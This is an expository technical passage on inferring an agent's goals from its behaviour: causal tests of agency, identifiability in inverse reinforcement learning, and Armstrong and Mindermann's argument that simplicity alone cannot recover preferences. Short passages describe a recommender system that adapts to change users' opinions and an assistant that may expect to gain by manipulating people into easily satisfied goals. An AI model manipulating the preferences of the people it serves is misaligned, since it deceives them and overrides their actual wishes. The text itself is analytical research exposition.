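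The creation process can also contain influences that a diagram of the finished system leaves out. Some researchers had proposed that a recommender system should maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of the user's actual clicks, so that it would have no incentive to change the user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues show that the diagram behind this proposal is ambiguous. If developers train the user model on past clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations changes the model's predictions, which changes what the system recommends. The system's policy then adapts to how its recommendations influence people, which the proposal was meant to prevent. If the predictions come from some other procedure, this chain of influence may not exist.

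### The choice of variables

Even with a fixed creation process, the labels depend on which variables the model includes. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a designer who draws a blueprint for a thermometer. The blueprint determines which thermometer gets built, and the thermometer determines whether the readings are correct.

| Variables in the model | Decision | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correctness | Blueprint | Correctness |
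| Thermometer, correctness | Thermometer | Correctness |
| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer |

The thermometer is a chance variable in the first model, a decision in the second and a utility in the third. These results are consistent, because the designer draws a blueprint to get a certain thermometer, and wants that thermometer because it will give correct readings. But someone who saw only the third model might conclude that the designer wanted this kind of thermometer for its own sake, and wrongly predict that the design would stay the same if the temperature scale changed.

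The choice of variables can also change the number of agents. In a common design for reinforcement learning, a critic predicts the reward for each action and an actor chooses the action with the highest prediction. In a detailed model, these are two agents. The critic tries to make accurate predictions and the actor tries to obtain a high predicted reward, but neither tries to obtain the reward itself. If we leave out the critic and its predictions, the model has a single agent that maximises the reward.

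A modeller can still get the diagram wrong by including the critic but treating the actor as an ordinary part of the environment. A standard analysis of that diagram would imply that the system has no incentive to influence the reward, which Kenton and colleagues reject as incorrect. They suggested that the single-agent model was a legitimate simplification, and Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) prove that it is in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*. For their proof, they define a coarse model as a valid simplification of a detailed one if translating an intervention into the coarse model's terms and then running that model gives the same answer as intervening in the detailed model and then translating the results.

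### Are reference frames arbitrary?

Abel and colleagues, who argue that agency depends on a reference frame, go further and call the choice of frame arbitrary. They start from a definition on which a system has agency if it has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. They apply their argument to each property in turn.

They illustrate the boundary problem with Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which may or may not count as part of the person. They illustrate the source of action by contrasting a bird flapping its wings with a wall that a wrecking ball knocks over, and note that the method of Kenton and colleagues settles such cases only relative to a choice of variables. Even a broken thermostat, stuck at 20 degrees, fits the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees, so they argue that observers need a principle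 for deciding which goals are meaningful. They also observe that a fixed rule responds differently to different inputs. One observer may count every such difference as adaptation, while another replies that the rule itself never changes.

The argument about adaptation relies partly on a theorem in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which states that every agent can be understood as searching over some other set of agents. The two-reading controller, for example, can be seen as switching between a rule that always keeps the heater on and one that always keeps it off. If the set contains the controller's own rule, it can also be seen as choosing that rule once and never switching.

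These examples show that observers can use more than one frame. To show that the choice between frames is arbitrary, Abel and colleagues would also need to show that there is no good reason to prefer one, and several results suggest that there is.

Their main technical support for the claim about boundaries is Jiang's *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (2019). Jiang considers a program that learns to play video games from the screen and shrinks each image before using it. We can treat the shrinking as part of the program or as part of the environment. Jiang shows that the optimal policy and the values of actions can depend on this choice, but the behaviour of many learning algorithms and a given policy's expected return from the start do not. Much of the paper develops an analysis that gives the same answer wherever one draws the boundary.

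Where the boundary lies affects which goals fit a program. Suppose a program plays as well as possible with the small images, but would play better with the full ones. If the shrinking is part of the environment, the program plays optimally, and winning is a compatible goal. If the shrinking is part of the program, winning fits only if we assume the program is not fully competent. Both descriptions predict the same moves, but what counts as missing information in the first counts as a mistake by the program in the second.

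Jørgensen and colleagues prove that, under two conditions, redescribing a system in coarser variables cannot turn parts that never adapt into an agent that does. The coarse model must be a valid simplification of the detailed one, with every intervention in it corresponding to an intervention in the detailed model. It must also preserve all the information about the variables that directly affect the supposed agent's action. Without this second condition, a fixed rule can seem to adapt. For example, a controller might heat when the air is cold and dry but not when it is cold and damp. An observer who records only the temperature will see it heat more often in a dry winter and may conclude that its policy has changed.

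Jørgensen and colleagues also tested whether it is useful to treat a country as an agent. They simulated five countries with a total of 1,000 citizens, who voted on how much their country should pollute. They then changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the new pollution levels by modelling each country as a single agent with its own preferences. Compared with assuming that pollution would not change, this reduced the error by 95 per cent under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves voting system, and by 89 per cent when the median vote decided. When a randomly chosen citizen decided, the error was 9 per cent larger. Part of that error probably comes from the luck of who gets chosen, since assuming no change also did much worse in this case. Still, the differences between voting systems give an observer evidence for deciding when to treat a country as an agent.

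Because a constant utility fits any behaviour, Jørgensen and colleagues call an agent *non-trivial* only if its behaviour changes when other mechanisms change. This excludes the two-reading controller even under the rule goal, because it follows the same rule whatever effect its actions have. But a program that does respond to changes still fits a constant utility, so the condition helps to decide whether the program is an agent, but doesn't show which goal it is pursuing.

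An observer who wants to know whether a program has a goal has good reason to test whether it adapts to changes in what its actions do, since only that kind of response is evidence that it acts because of the results. The controller responds to its readings, but not to such changes. A different standard of adaptation may suit a study of learning. Abel and colleagues leave open how to select a frame, but suggest that predictive or explanatory power might serve as a principle. If it does, agency still depends on a frame, but the choice of frame is not arbitrary.

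### The same code with different goals

Two copies of the same program can also pursue different goals if the goal refers to the program itself. Suppose two trading programs run identical code that instructs each to increase the balance of "my account". In a shared market, the first tries to move money into account 1 and the second into account 2, so they may end up competing. If a utility function assigns numbers to states of the world, the two programs have different utility functions.

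The code contains a rule $f(i, w)$ rather than either copy's utility function. The rule assigns a number to each state of the world $w$ once we know which account $i$ is "mine". The first copy maximises $f(1,w)$ and the second maximises $f(2,w)$. If the instruction were to increase the total in both accounts, the copies would share a single utility function, because it would make no difference which copy was which. Programs that learn from reward raise the same issue, because each copy adjusts its behaviour to increase its own reward signal, and the two signals are separate physical quantities.

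If the utility function applies to each program's own history of inputs and actions, the copies do have the same goal, which is to receive inputs that report a high balance. Because the copies have the same policy, any utility function over such histories that fits one also fits the other. But this description omits whose balance each input reports, which someone would need to know to predict whether the copies will cooperate.

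An experimenter can use the causal test to distinguish the two goals without reading the code. Suppose the market introduces a fee that makes certain trades unprofitable for account 1, and both programs can learn about it. The first program should change how it trades. If the experimenter holds the first program's policy fixed, the second has no reason to change. The test therefore assigns each copy a different utility variable, even though their code is identical.

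## How far optimal behaviour determines a reward function

The causal test can show which variables a program's goal is about, but not how much the program values each outcome. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover those values, in the form of a reward function, from the program's policy. This reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts with a reward function and looks for a policy that earns as much reward as possible. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) set out the inverse problem formally. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Ng and Russell had two uses in mind: modelling how people and animals learn, and giving an artificial agent a reward function that leads it to behave successfully.

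Most theorems on this problem assume that the observer knows the environment exactly and knows that the program is either optimal or noisily rational to a known degree. Even then, many reward functions usually fit the evidence, and doubts about the program's competence or beliefs only add to the ambiguity. The reward functions that an observer cannot distinguish using a given kind of evidence form the *ambiguity set* of that evidence.

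### Every reward that makes a policy optimal

For an optimal policy in a known environment, Ng and Russell found that the compatible rewards are the solutions to a list of linear inequalities. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, state them for rewards that depend only on the state in which the program arrives. For every action $a$,

$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \ge 0$$

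Here $R$ lists the reward for each state. $P_\pi$ holds the probabilities of moving between states under the policy, and $P_a$ holds those probabilities when the program takes action $a$. The vector $(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$ lists the value of each state under the policy. Each row therefore means that following the policy is at least as good as taking action $a$ once and following the policy afterwards.

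For a larder heater that always stays off, the inequalities reduce to $r_C \ge r_W$. Rewards of 1 for cold and 0 for warm satisfy this, as do 1,000 and 999, or 5 and 5. For the two-reading controller, only a constant reward satisfies the inequalities, which agrees with the direct calculation.

A constant reward satisfies every such list of inequalities, and multiplying any solution by a positive number gives another. More data from the same environment cannot help, because the inequalities are already based on the whole policy. To choose among the solutions, Ng and Russell preferred rewards that make the observed actions much better than the alternatives, with a penalty that favours rewards of zero in most states. This is a convenient way to select one reward function, but the behaviour provides no evidence that it is the right one.

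Linear constraints make it easy to combine evidence. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) consider several demonstrators who each fall short of the optimum by a declared amount. Each declaration becomes a linear constraint on the reward, and only rewards that satisfy every constraint remain. Kim and colleagues prove that adding a demonstrator can shrink this set but never enlarge it. One of their guarantees holds even if no demonstrator is close to optimal, as long as the demonstrations cover enough of the environment.

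### Potential shaping

Some rewards in the ambiguity set look nothing like each other. Choose any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state, and change the reward to

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

This change is called potential shaping. Over a whole run, the potential added on entering a state cancels the potential subtracted on leaving it, so only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, where $s_0$ is the starting state. Every policy's return from a given state shifts by the same amount, so the optimal policies do not change.

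Engineers often add extra rewards to speed up training, such as a small bonus for getting closer to a target, but sometimes the program then learns to do something other than the intended task. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that bonuses of the form above never change which policies are optimal. Multiplying the reward by a positive number doesn't either, but no other change is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies unless one knows more about the environment.

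If the controller has the rule goal and a discount of 0.9, and the potential is 10 for warm and 0 for cold, heating at a cold reading earns $1 + 0.9 \times 10 - 0 = 10$, and staying off at a warm reading earns $1 + 0 - 10 = -9$. The last two columns of the table give the value of each action if the controller acts optimally afterwards.

| Reading and action | Rule goal | Shaped reward | Value, rule goal | Value, shaped reward |
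|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold, heat | 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Cold, off | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Warm, off | 1 | −9 | 10 | 0 |
| Warm, heat | 0 | −1 | 9 | −1 |

At a warm reading, staying off is still the better action even though heating earns a higher shaped reward, because staying off leads back to a cold reading, where heating earns 10. Under both rewards, the right action is worth exactly 1 more than the wrong one at each reading. The controller's policy is uniquely optimal for both, and a noisily rational program would make the same mistakes equally often under both.

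If the heater is reversed, so that *heat* leads to a cold reading and *off* leads to a warm one, and both reward columns stay the same, the best policy under the rule goal is still to heat when cold and stay off when warm. Under the shaped reward, a program can now collect 10 at every step by heating at a cold reading, for a discounted total of 100. From a warm reading, heating is worth $-1 + 0.9 \times 100 = 89$, while staying off is worth only 71.1. The two rewards ranked all policies the same way with the original heater, but with the reversed one, the best action at a warm reading is to stay off under the rule goal and to heat under the shaped reward.

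This is consistent with the guarantee, which holds in every environment with the same discount but applies to a formula that includes the next state. If we recalculated the bonus from the reading that actually follows, it would not change which policy is optimal, even after the reversal. The column of four numbers, however, was calculated from the original heater's effects. With that heater, the formula and the column always give the same reward, so no behaviour in that environment could show which of them describes the program's goal.

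### What a program's mistakes reveal

An optimal policy shows only which action is better, whereas a noisily rational one also shows by how much, because the size of the difference affects how often the program makes a mistake. If the larder heater stays off 73 per cent of the time and $\beta = 1$, then staying off must be better than heating by $\log(0.73/0.27)$, or about 1. If rewards depend only on the next reading, cold earns about one unit more than warm. If the heater never made a mistake, its behaviour would be compatible with any gap from zero upwards.

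Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe the whole ambiguity set for a closely related kind of program, one that maximises its reward plus $\lambda$ times the entropy of its choices. Such a program gives every action some probability. Pick any function $v$ that assigns a number to each state. Exactly one reward then produces the policy $\pi$ with $v$ as the value of each state:

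$$f(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s') + v(s)$$

where $T(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability of reaching $s'$. The policy fixes the first term and leaves $v$ completely free. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, a reward consists of $nk$ numbers. The policy supplies only $n(k-1)$ of them, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1, so $n$ numbers remain undetermined. For a noisy version of the controller, two of the four rewards stay open.

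Suppose this noisy controller follows its rule 73 per cent of the time at either reading, with $\lambda = 1$. Setting $v = 0$ gives a reward of −0.31 for following the rule and −1.31 for breaking it. Setting $v = 13.13$ at both readings gives the rule goal, and lowering $v$ at the warm reading to 3.13 gives the shaped reward in the table. Cao and colleagues explain that the ambiguity arises because a choice depends on the immediate reward plus the value of what comes next, and the policy reveals only this sum, up to a constant in each state.

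*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces this ambiguity to a 2002 result by the economists Magnac and Thesmar, and *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the theorem to infinite sets of states and actions. Other recent work chooses one reward from the set by convention. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) adds a normalisation condition, and *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) takes a least-squares solution. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead assumes that the true reward has a simple structure, such as mostly zero entries. That assumption can narrow the set, but evidence for it must come from something other than the policy.

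### Other kinds of evidence

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out ambiguity sets for many kinds of data, assuming an unlimited amount of each. They allow the reward to depend on the next state as well as the current state and action. This adds a source of ambiguity, which they call $S'$-redistribution. For example, if an action can lead to two states, raising the reward for one and lowering it for the other can leave the expected reward unchanged. $S'$-redistribution also includes any change to the reward for an impossible step.

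| What the observer knows | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| All optimal actions in every state | Any change that leaves the same actions optimal |
| A noisily rational policy | Potential shaping and redistribution |
| The exact return of every possible run | Shaping with zero potential at the start; rewards on unreachable steps |
| Noisy comparisons of complete runs | Shaping with equal potential at every starting state; rewards on unreachable steps |
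| Choices between lotteries over complete runs | The same as for noisy comparisons, and also the scale |
| Noisy comparisons of parts of runs | Only rewards on impossible steps |

The second row covers both the noisy policies defined at the start and those that Cao and colleagues study, because Skalse and colleagues prove that the two kinds leave the same ambiguity about the reward function.

Comparisons usually come from a person who judges which of two examples of behaviour is better. The last row is so informative because the parts being compared can be as short as a single step. Suppose someone who is noisily rational with $\beta = 1$ compares one step of heating at a cold reading with no step at all. They will prefer the step 73 per cent of the time if they judge by the rule goal, and 99.995 per cent of the time if they judge by the shaped reward. Comparing complete runs from the same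 start would not reveal this difference, because shaping changes all their returns by the same amount.

Comparisons from a judge who never makes a mistake are less informative than noisy ones, because they reveal only the order of the runs. Runs worth 0, 1 and 10 have the same order as runs worth 0, 9 and 10, but a program choosing between the middle run and an even chance of the best or the worst should gamble in the first case and take the middle run in the second. Noisy comparisons also reveal the size of the gaps, but only if the noise has exactly the assumed form, and Skalse and colleagues warn that human data rarely fits such assumptions perfectly.

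### When the ambiguity is harmless

An observer often needs only something that can be computed from the reward, such as an optimal policy. Skalse and colleagues call an ambiguity tolerable for a given use if every reward that fits the data leads to the same result. For example, we can use either the rule goal or the shaped reward to reproduce the controller's policy with the original heater. Almost all the kinds of data they study are enough to find an optimal policy in the same environment. The main exception is error-free comparison, for the reason just given.

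Skalse and Abate prove that all the rewards compatible with a noisily rational policy in a given environment rank all policies there in the same order, including those that are not optimal. An optimal policy does not guarantee this except in tiny environments. Suppose we change the rule goal so that heating at a warm reading carries a penalty of 100. The controller's policy is still uniquely optimal. But if the first reading is cold, a heater that is always on does better than one that is always off under the original rule goal, and far worse under the changed one. Such differences in ranking matter whenever someone trains a new program on the inferred reward and the training stops short of an optimal policy.

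*Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) applies a similar idea to games in which one player responds to another's strategy. A single noisy response gives one fewer independent number than the player has actions. If the reward has more unknown parameters than that, one response cannot determine it exactly. A reward that predicts approximately the same responses would often be enough, but observing one fixed pair of strategies may not identify even such a reward.

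### Two environments or two discount factors

An observer who wants to predict behaviour after a change in the environment needs to know more. Cao and colleagues compare this with the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 criticism of economic forecasting. People's decision rules depend on their circumstances, so a model fitted to old decisions may fail once a government changes policy.

Their second theorem shows that an observer can narrow down the reward by seeing how programs with that reward behave in two environments, or with two discount factors. If the two cases differ enough, either the reward is unique up to a constant or no reward fits both. A change to the reward leaves behaviour the same only if it has the form $w(s) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[w(s')]$ in the first case and $\tilde w(s) - \tilde\gamma\, \tilde{\mathbb{E}}[\tilde w(s')]$ in the second. The cases differ enough if these two expressions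 can be equal for every state and action only when $w$ or $\tilde w$ is constant.

The original and the reversed heater pass this test. Let $d$ be the value of $w$ at warm minus its value at cold, and define $\tilde d$ the same way for $\tilde w$. The reversed heater swaps the outcomes of *heat* and *off*, so comparing the two actions at either reading gives $\tilde d = -d$. Comparing heating at warm with staying off at cold gives $(1-\gamma)d = (1+\gamma)\tilde d$. Both equations hold only if $d = 0$, so $w$ is constant.

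Suppose now that the noisy controller follows its rule 73 per cent of the time with both heaters. Among all rewards for readings and actions, only the rule goal and versions of it with a constant added fit. Under the causal test, the controller is not an agent because it never adapts. By this theorem, its reward is unique up to an added constant, but that reward is trivial because it restates the rule, so uniqueness does not show that a reward is a useful description.

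By contrast, a noisy program whose goal is to change the reading would, after the reversal, mostly stay off when cold and heat when warm. No reward that depends only on the reading and the action fits its behaviour with both heaters, so the observer can infer that the reward depends on something else, such as the next reading.

A second discount factor also distinguishes the two rewards, even with the original heater. With a discount of 0.5, the rule goal still favours staying off at a warm reading, but the shaped reward favours heating, because the 10 units available afterwards now count for too little. A deadline can also distinguish them, because only the immediate reward matters on the last step, and the shaped reward then favours heating at a warm reading. Cao and colleagues give conditions under which optimal behaviour with a known deadline determines the reward up to a constant, provided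 the reward does not change over time and the observer knows what the program receives at the end. In the controller's environment, a run of two steps is long enough.

Rewards that depend only on the current state can sometimes be determined from optimal behaviour in a single environment. Cao and colleagues show that this can fail when the states fall into groups that the program must visit in turn. For example, suppose a program alternates between choosing and seeing a result, and the discount factor is 0.9. Adding 9 to the reward in every choosing state and subtracting 10 in every result state leaves the optimal behaviour unchanged, because the discounted loss cancels the gain.

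### Why a small change can defeat the inference

Skalse and Abate appear to reach the opposite conclusion. They prove that a reward learned from a policy in one environment is not guaranteed to give the right optimal policies in another if the transition probabilities differ at all. Skalse and colleagues had already shown that, wherever the two environments differ, the learned reward may be equivalent to any reward whatsoever.

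The difference arises partly because Cao and colleagues use behaviour from two environments, and partly because they do not allow the reward to depend on the next state. The same action at the same reading leads to a different next reading with the original heater than with the reversed one, so no combination of reading, action and next reading occurs in both environments. If the reward may depend on the next reading, behaviour with one heater gives no information about rewards with the other, and observing both still leaves a separate ambiguity in the rewards for each.

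A much smaller change can have the same effect. Suppose that staying off usually leaves the room cold but has a 1 per cent chance of warming it. Add $99k$ to the reward when it warms the room and subtract $k$ when it doesn't. The average change is $0.01 \times 99k - 0.99k = 0$, so behaviour stays the same. If the chance of warming rises to 2 per cent, the average change becomes $k$, which can be any size. But a large $k$ means enormous rewards for rare events. An observer with good reason to rule those out could still make useful predictions about environments that differ only slightly.

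How serious this problem is therefore depends on whether the program's reward can depend on outcomes, as it does for many ordinary goals, such as reaching a target or keeping a room warm. If the goal depends only on which state the program reaches, the observer can specify this in advance, which rules out most redistributions of reward. If nothing is known about the goal, the cautious choice is to allow a different reward for every combination of state, action and outcome.

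### Choosing which environments to observe

In practice, a second environment helps only if it differs enough from the first to change behaviour noticeably. Suppose the original heater does the opposite of what it should once in every hundred steps. A noisy program with the rule goal would stay off at a warm reading 73.1 per cent of the time, and one with the shaped reward 70.5 per cent of the time. Telling them apart would take a thousand or more warm readings. With the fully reversed heater, the second program would almost never stay off, so a handful of readings would be enough. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, measure the difference between two environments as an angle between their transition laws, and prove that the larger this angle is, the better the recovered reward transfers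 to a new environment.

Amin and Singh let the observer choose the environments. They assume that the reward depends on the state and that the program acts optimally. *Representational* ambiguity remains in every environment, because adding a constant to the reward or multiplying it by a positive number never changes what is optimal. They require the observer to identify the reward up to these changes only when the true reward is not constant. *Experimental* ambiguity remains only because the observer has not yet tried the right environment.

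An observer who can build any environment can remove the experimental ambiguity to any desired precision. The observer first pairs up the states and lets the program stay in its current state or move to the other one in the pair. Its choice shows which of the two it prefers. One environment can test all the pairs at once, so each round halves the number of candidates for the best state, and the same procedure finds the worst. For every other state, the program then chooses between staying there and a gamble that leads permanently to either the best or the worst state. Adjusting the odds until the program is indifferent shows where the state's reward lies between those of the worst and best states. The number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of the ratio of the number of states to the permitted error. For 1,000 states and an error of 1 per cent of the range, about 27 environments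 would be enough.

These environments may be impossible to build, so Amin and Singh also consider an observer who can only put up walls in a maze. Suppose a program always walks to square $x$. Square $y$ might also carry some reward, but the program's behaviour in the original maze would not show it. With new walls, the program might go to $y$ when $y$ is four steps away and $x$ is eleven. If the discount is 0.8 and the program stays where it arrives, $y$ must be worth at least $0.8^7$ times as much as $x$, or about a fifth. At each stage, their method picks the maze that is guaranteed to rule out the most reward functions. They prove that this does almost as well as the best possible plan that uses somewhat fewer mazes. In simulations on a grid of 100 squares, where the best square was worth 10, even the best single maze left an error of more than 5 in the reward of some square.

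One well-chosen environment can sometimes be enough to teach a reward that also works in another. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) compares two gridworlds with the same kinds of squares in different layouts. Teaching the reward in the first layout leaves an ambiguity that can cause failures in the second, even with unlimited feedback, but teaching it in the second gives a reward that works in both.

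Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, adapt this approach to noisy demonstrators and limited data. Their observer chooses from a fixed list of environments. A robotics laboratory might be in this position if it can easily change an object's weight or friction but needs a skilled operator for each demonstration. The method first goes through the whole list to estimate the reward roughly. It then repeatedly chooses the environment that would reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain and that affect behaviour somewhere on the list. After $n$ rounds, the loss from using the estimated reward in any listed environment falls roughly in proportion to $1/n$, however long the list is. In environments that are not on the list, some error may remain that no amount of data can remove. In their experiments,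 the method needed as few as a fifth as many demonstrations as the alternatives to learn a reward that transferred equally well. The guarantees assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the observer knows how noisy the demonstrator is. If the demonstrator is not optimal in the assumed sense, the guarantees still hold, but with an extra error proportional to the shortfall.

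## When the program may be irrational

An observer who knows how competent a program is can usually rule out some rewards, even if many remain. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) consider an observer who lacks that knowledge and tries to infer what a human wants from what the human does. Most of their argument applies to any program. A student who misses a deadline probably didn't want to miss it, and a chess program that loses was probably not trying to lose. To conclude either, the observer needs some view of how wants lead to actions and where that process goes wrong.

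Armstrong and Mindermann represent this process as a *planner*, a function $p$ that takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner contains all of a program's competence and errors. A planner-reward pair $(p,R)$ is compatible with a policy $\pi$ if $p(R)=\pi$. Their first theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, some planner maps the reward function to the policy. The proof uses a planner that returns $\pi$ whatever reward function it receives, so behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function.

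The theorem does not depend on that one odd planner. Suppose an observer of the two-reading heating controller considers only the warmth goal, the change goal and the rule goal. A planner assigns one of the four possible policies to each goal, so there are $4^3 = 64$ planners. For each goal, exactly 16 planners assign it the controller's policy. If the observer starts out treating all 64 planners as equally likely, watching the controller therefore teaches them nothing about its goal. Other starting probabilities would favour one goal over another, but the observer can't tell from the controller's behaviour which probabilities to start from.

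Observing the program more, even in new environments, does not help identify its goal. Amin and Singh could remove most of the ambiguity by choosing environments, but only because they knew the program was optimal in each of them. If the description of the state includes which environment the program is in, a single policy covers all the environments, and the theorem applies to that policy. For example, watching a noisy controller with both the original and the reversed heater left only the rule goal and versions of it with a constant added. Once the controller's competence is in doubt, the warmth goal fits again, because the program could be bad at keeping rooms warm and never learn what its heater does.

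An assistant that acts on the wrong reward may do a great deal of harm. A policy's regret under a reward function is the return it gives up compared with the best policy for that reward. For rewards between −1 and 1, every policy $\pi$ satisfies

$$\max_R \mathrm{Reg}(\pi,R) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\max_{\pi',R}\mathrm{Reg}(\pi',R)$$

Whatever the assistant does, some reward function compatible with the human's behaviour makes its regret at least half the worst possible regret. Suppose the assistant chooses once whether to heat a room, and the owner's reward is 1 for the preferred temperature and −1 for the other. The worst possible regret is 2. An assistant that heats with probability $q$ has an expected regret of $2q$ if the owner wants the room cold and $2(1-q)$ if the owner wants it warm, and at least one of these is 1 or more. Armstrong and Mindermann take the bound from earlier work on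 agents that receive a corrupted reward signal. The bound covers only the worst case, so it does not show how likely regret that large is.

### Three degenerate pairs

Three planner-reward pairs fit any deterministic policy. For the controller, they are as follows.

| Planner | Reward | What the pair implies |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: returns the controller's rule for every reward | 0 for everything | The controller wants nothing |
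| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | The rule goal: 1 for following the rule, 0 for breaking it | The controller wants to do exactly what it does |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | The negative of the rule goal: −1 for following the rule, 0 for breaking it | The controller wants to break its rule and fails every time |

When the reading is cold, for instance, the anti-greedy planner compares −1 for heating with 0 for staying off and picks the lower number, so it heats. Armstrong and Mindermann call such pairs of planner and reward degenerate. Few people would accept any of them as an account of a human being, and the obvious way to exclude them is to prefer simpler explanations. Description length already counted against the rule goal when it was compared with a short goal and a standard optimiser. Now the planner is unknown too,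 so the observer has to add its length to the reward's.

### The argument that simplicity is not enough

Let $K(p,R)$ be the length of the shortest program that outputs both the planner and the reward. A program that outputs a compatible pair needs only a short extra instruction to produce the policy, by applying the planner to the reward. So $K(\pi)$ is at most slightly more than $K(p,R)$ for every compatible pair. Conversely, a program that outputs the policy needs only a few more instructions to produce each degenerate pair, such as "ignore the reward and return this policy". So no compatible pair can have a much shorter program than the degenerate ones.

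A separate argument applies to pairs that look sensible. The negative of a planner $p$ is the planner $-p$ for which $-p(R) = p(-R)$. Applying $-p$ to $-R$ therefore gives $p(R)$, because the two minus signs cancel. So every compatible pair has a twin with the opposite reward, and the two differ in length by only the few bits needed to add or remove the signs. If one pair describes a person who wants to be healthy and mostly acts sensibly, its twin describes the same person as wanting to be ill and mostly acting against that goal.

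The last premise is that a *reasonable* pair is much longer than the shortest pair. A reasonable pair agrees with human judgements about what a person wants and when they act irrationally. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that it must therefore specify the size of every bias. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements of rationality also vary between cultures, between individuals, and in the same person over time, so a particular pair contains information about whoever is judging as well as the person judged. And despite a very long search, nobody has found a simple rule for inferring preferences from behaviour.

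Armstrong and Mindermann present this premise as a conjecture and describe their support for it as mostly qualitative. A formal proof would be hard to give, since formally defining "reasonable" would come close to solving the problem.

The conjecture is also the premise most likely to fail for computer programs. The short exhaustive-search program for perfect chess contains the rules for winning. If no shorter program plays as well, "wants to win and searches perfectly" is among the shortest pairs. The indifferent pair is about as short, but only because the shortest way to write out its policy includes the same search and the same rules for winning. Someone who found that program would therefore have found the goal, even if it was labeled as something else in the pair.

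Physics allows the same kind of relabelling. One can call the whole history of the universe its "initial condition" and leave the laws of nature blank, and the shortest description of that initial condition will presumably still contain the laws. Physicists can ignore this because both versions lead to the same predictions. An assistant meant to help the chess player cannot ignore the difference between a pair and its twin. "Wants to lose, and always picks the worst move for losing" is about as short as the sensible description and predicts every move equally well, but it implies that the assistant should help the player lose. Knowing that the program's training rewarded winning doesn't show which description is right either, because a program that fit either one would make the same winning moves and receive the same rewards.

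### Which language, and which kind of simplicity?

The claims about degenerate pairs and twins are theorems only for some programming languages. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language *c-reasonable* if converting any compatible pair into a degenerate pair or a twin adds at most $c$ bits. They rely on intuition to judge whether $c$ is small enough. They acknowledge that their conclusion is false in a language contrived to give the reasonable pair the one-character description "0". This is a weak objection in practice, because such a language would already contain the answer.

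A more serious gap is that pairs of similar length need not have similar probability. If the observer weights pairs by length, as Orseau and colleagues weight devices, a difference of only ten bits makes the observer almost certain of the shorter twin. But which twin is shorter may depend on whether the language has a built-in command for finding a maximum or a minimum. That convention is not evidence about the program's goal, so the observer's confidence would have no basis.

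Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting running time does not rule out the indifferent pair, which runs as fast as the policy itself. Counting only the reward's length favours the zero reward, and counting only the planner's length favours the greedy planner. One could exclude all three degenerate pairs by requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that one can then combine two of these pairs, using each in different states. For example, the controller could be indifferent at cold readings and greedy for the rule goal at warm ones.

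### What normative assumptions add

To choose between pairs of planner and reward, the observer must make assumptions about one or the other that it cannot infer from behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and compare the problem with David Hume's argument that facts about what *is* cannot establish what *ought* to be.

An assumption of this kind can be very modest. For example, the observer might assume that a program achieves its own goal better than random actions would. This excludes the pair in which the chess program's goal is to lose, as well as the controller's indifferent and anti-greedy pairs in the table. It still permits the rule goal with a greedy planner, so the observer must also restrict what the reward may depend on. The follow-up post *normative assumptions need not be complex* argues that such assumptions can lead an observer to a reasonable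 reward even though they contain little information.

As for where they come from, Armstrong and Mindermann note that people constantly judge what others want and when others are being irrational, and that these judgements often agree. Since the theorem applies to human observers too, people must share some assumptions that they did not learn from behaviour alone. (Evidence about how a program computes its actions may also help, if the observer can tell what its internal quantities stand for.)

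These assumptions also determine what counts as manipulation. Suppose people buy a product after seeing a manipulative advertisement. Under one pair, they have a new taste and are satisfying it rationally. Under another, they have kept their old taste and bought the product because the advertisement impaired their planner. Both pairs predict the same purchases. Armstrong and Mindermann show that an assistant that gives even a small probability to the first pair may expect to gain by changing people's behaviour, if it can give them a goal that is very easy to satisfy.

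### Learning the biases along with the rewards

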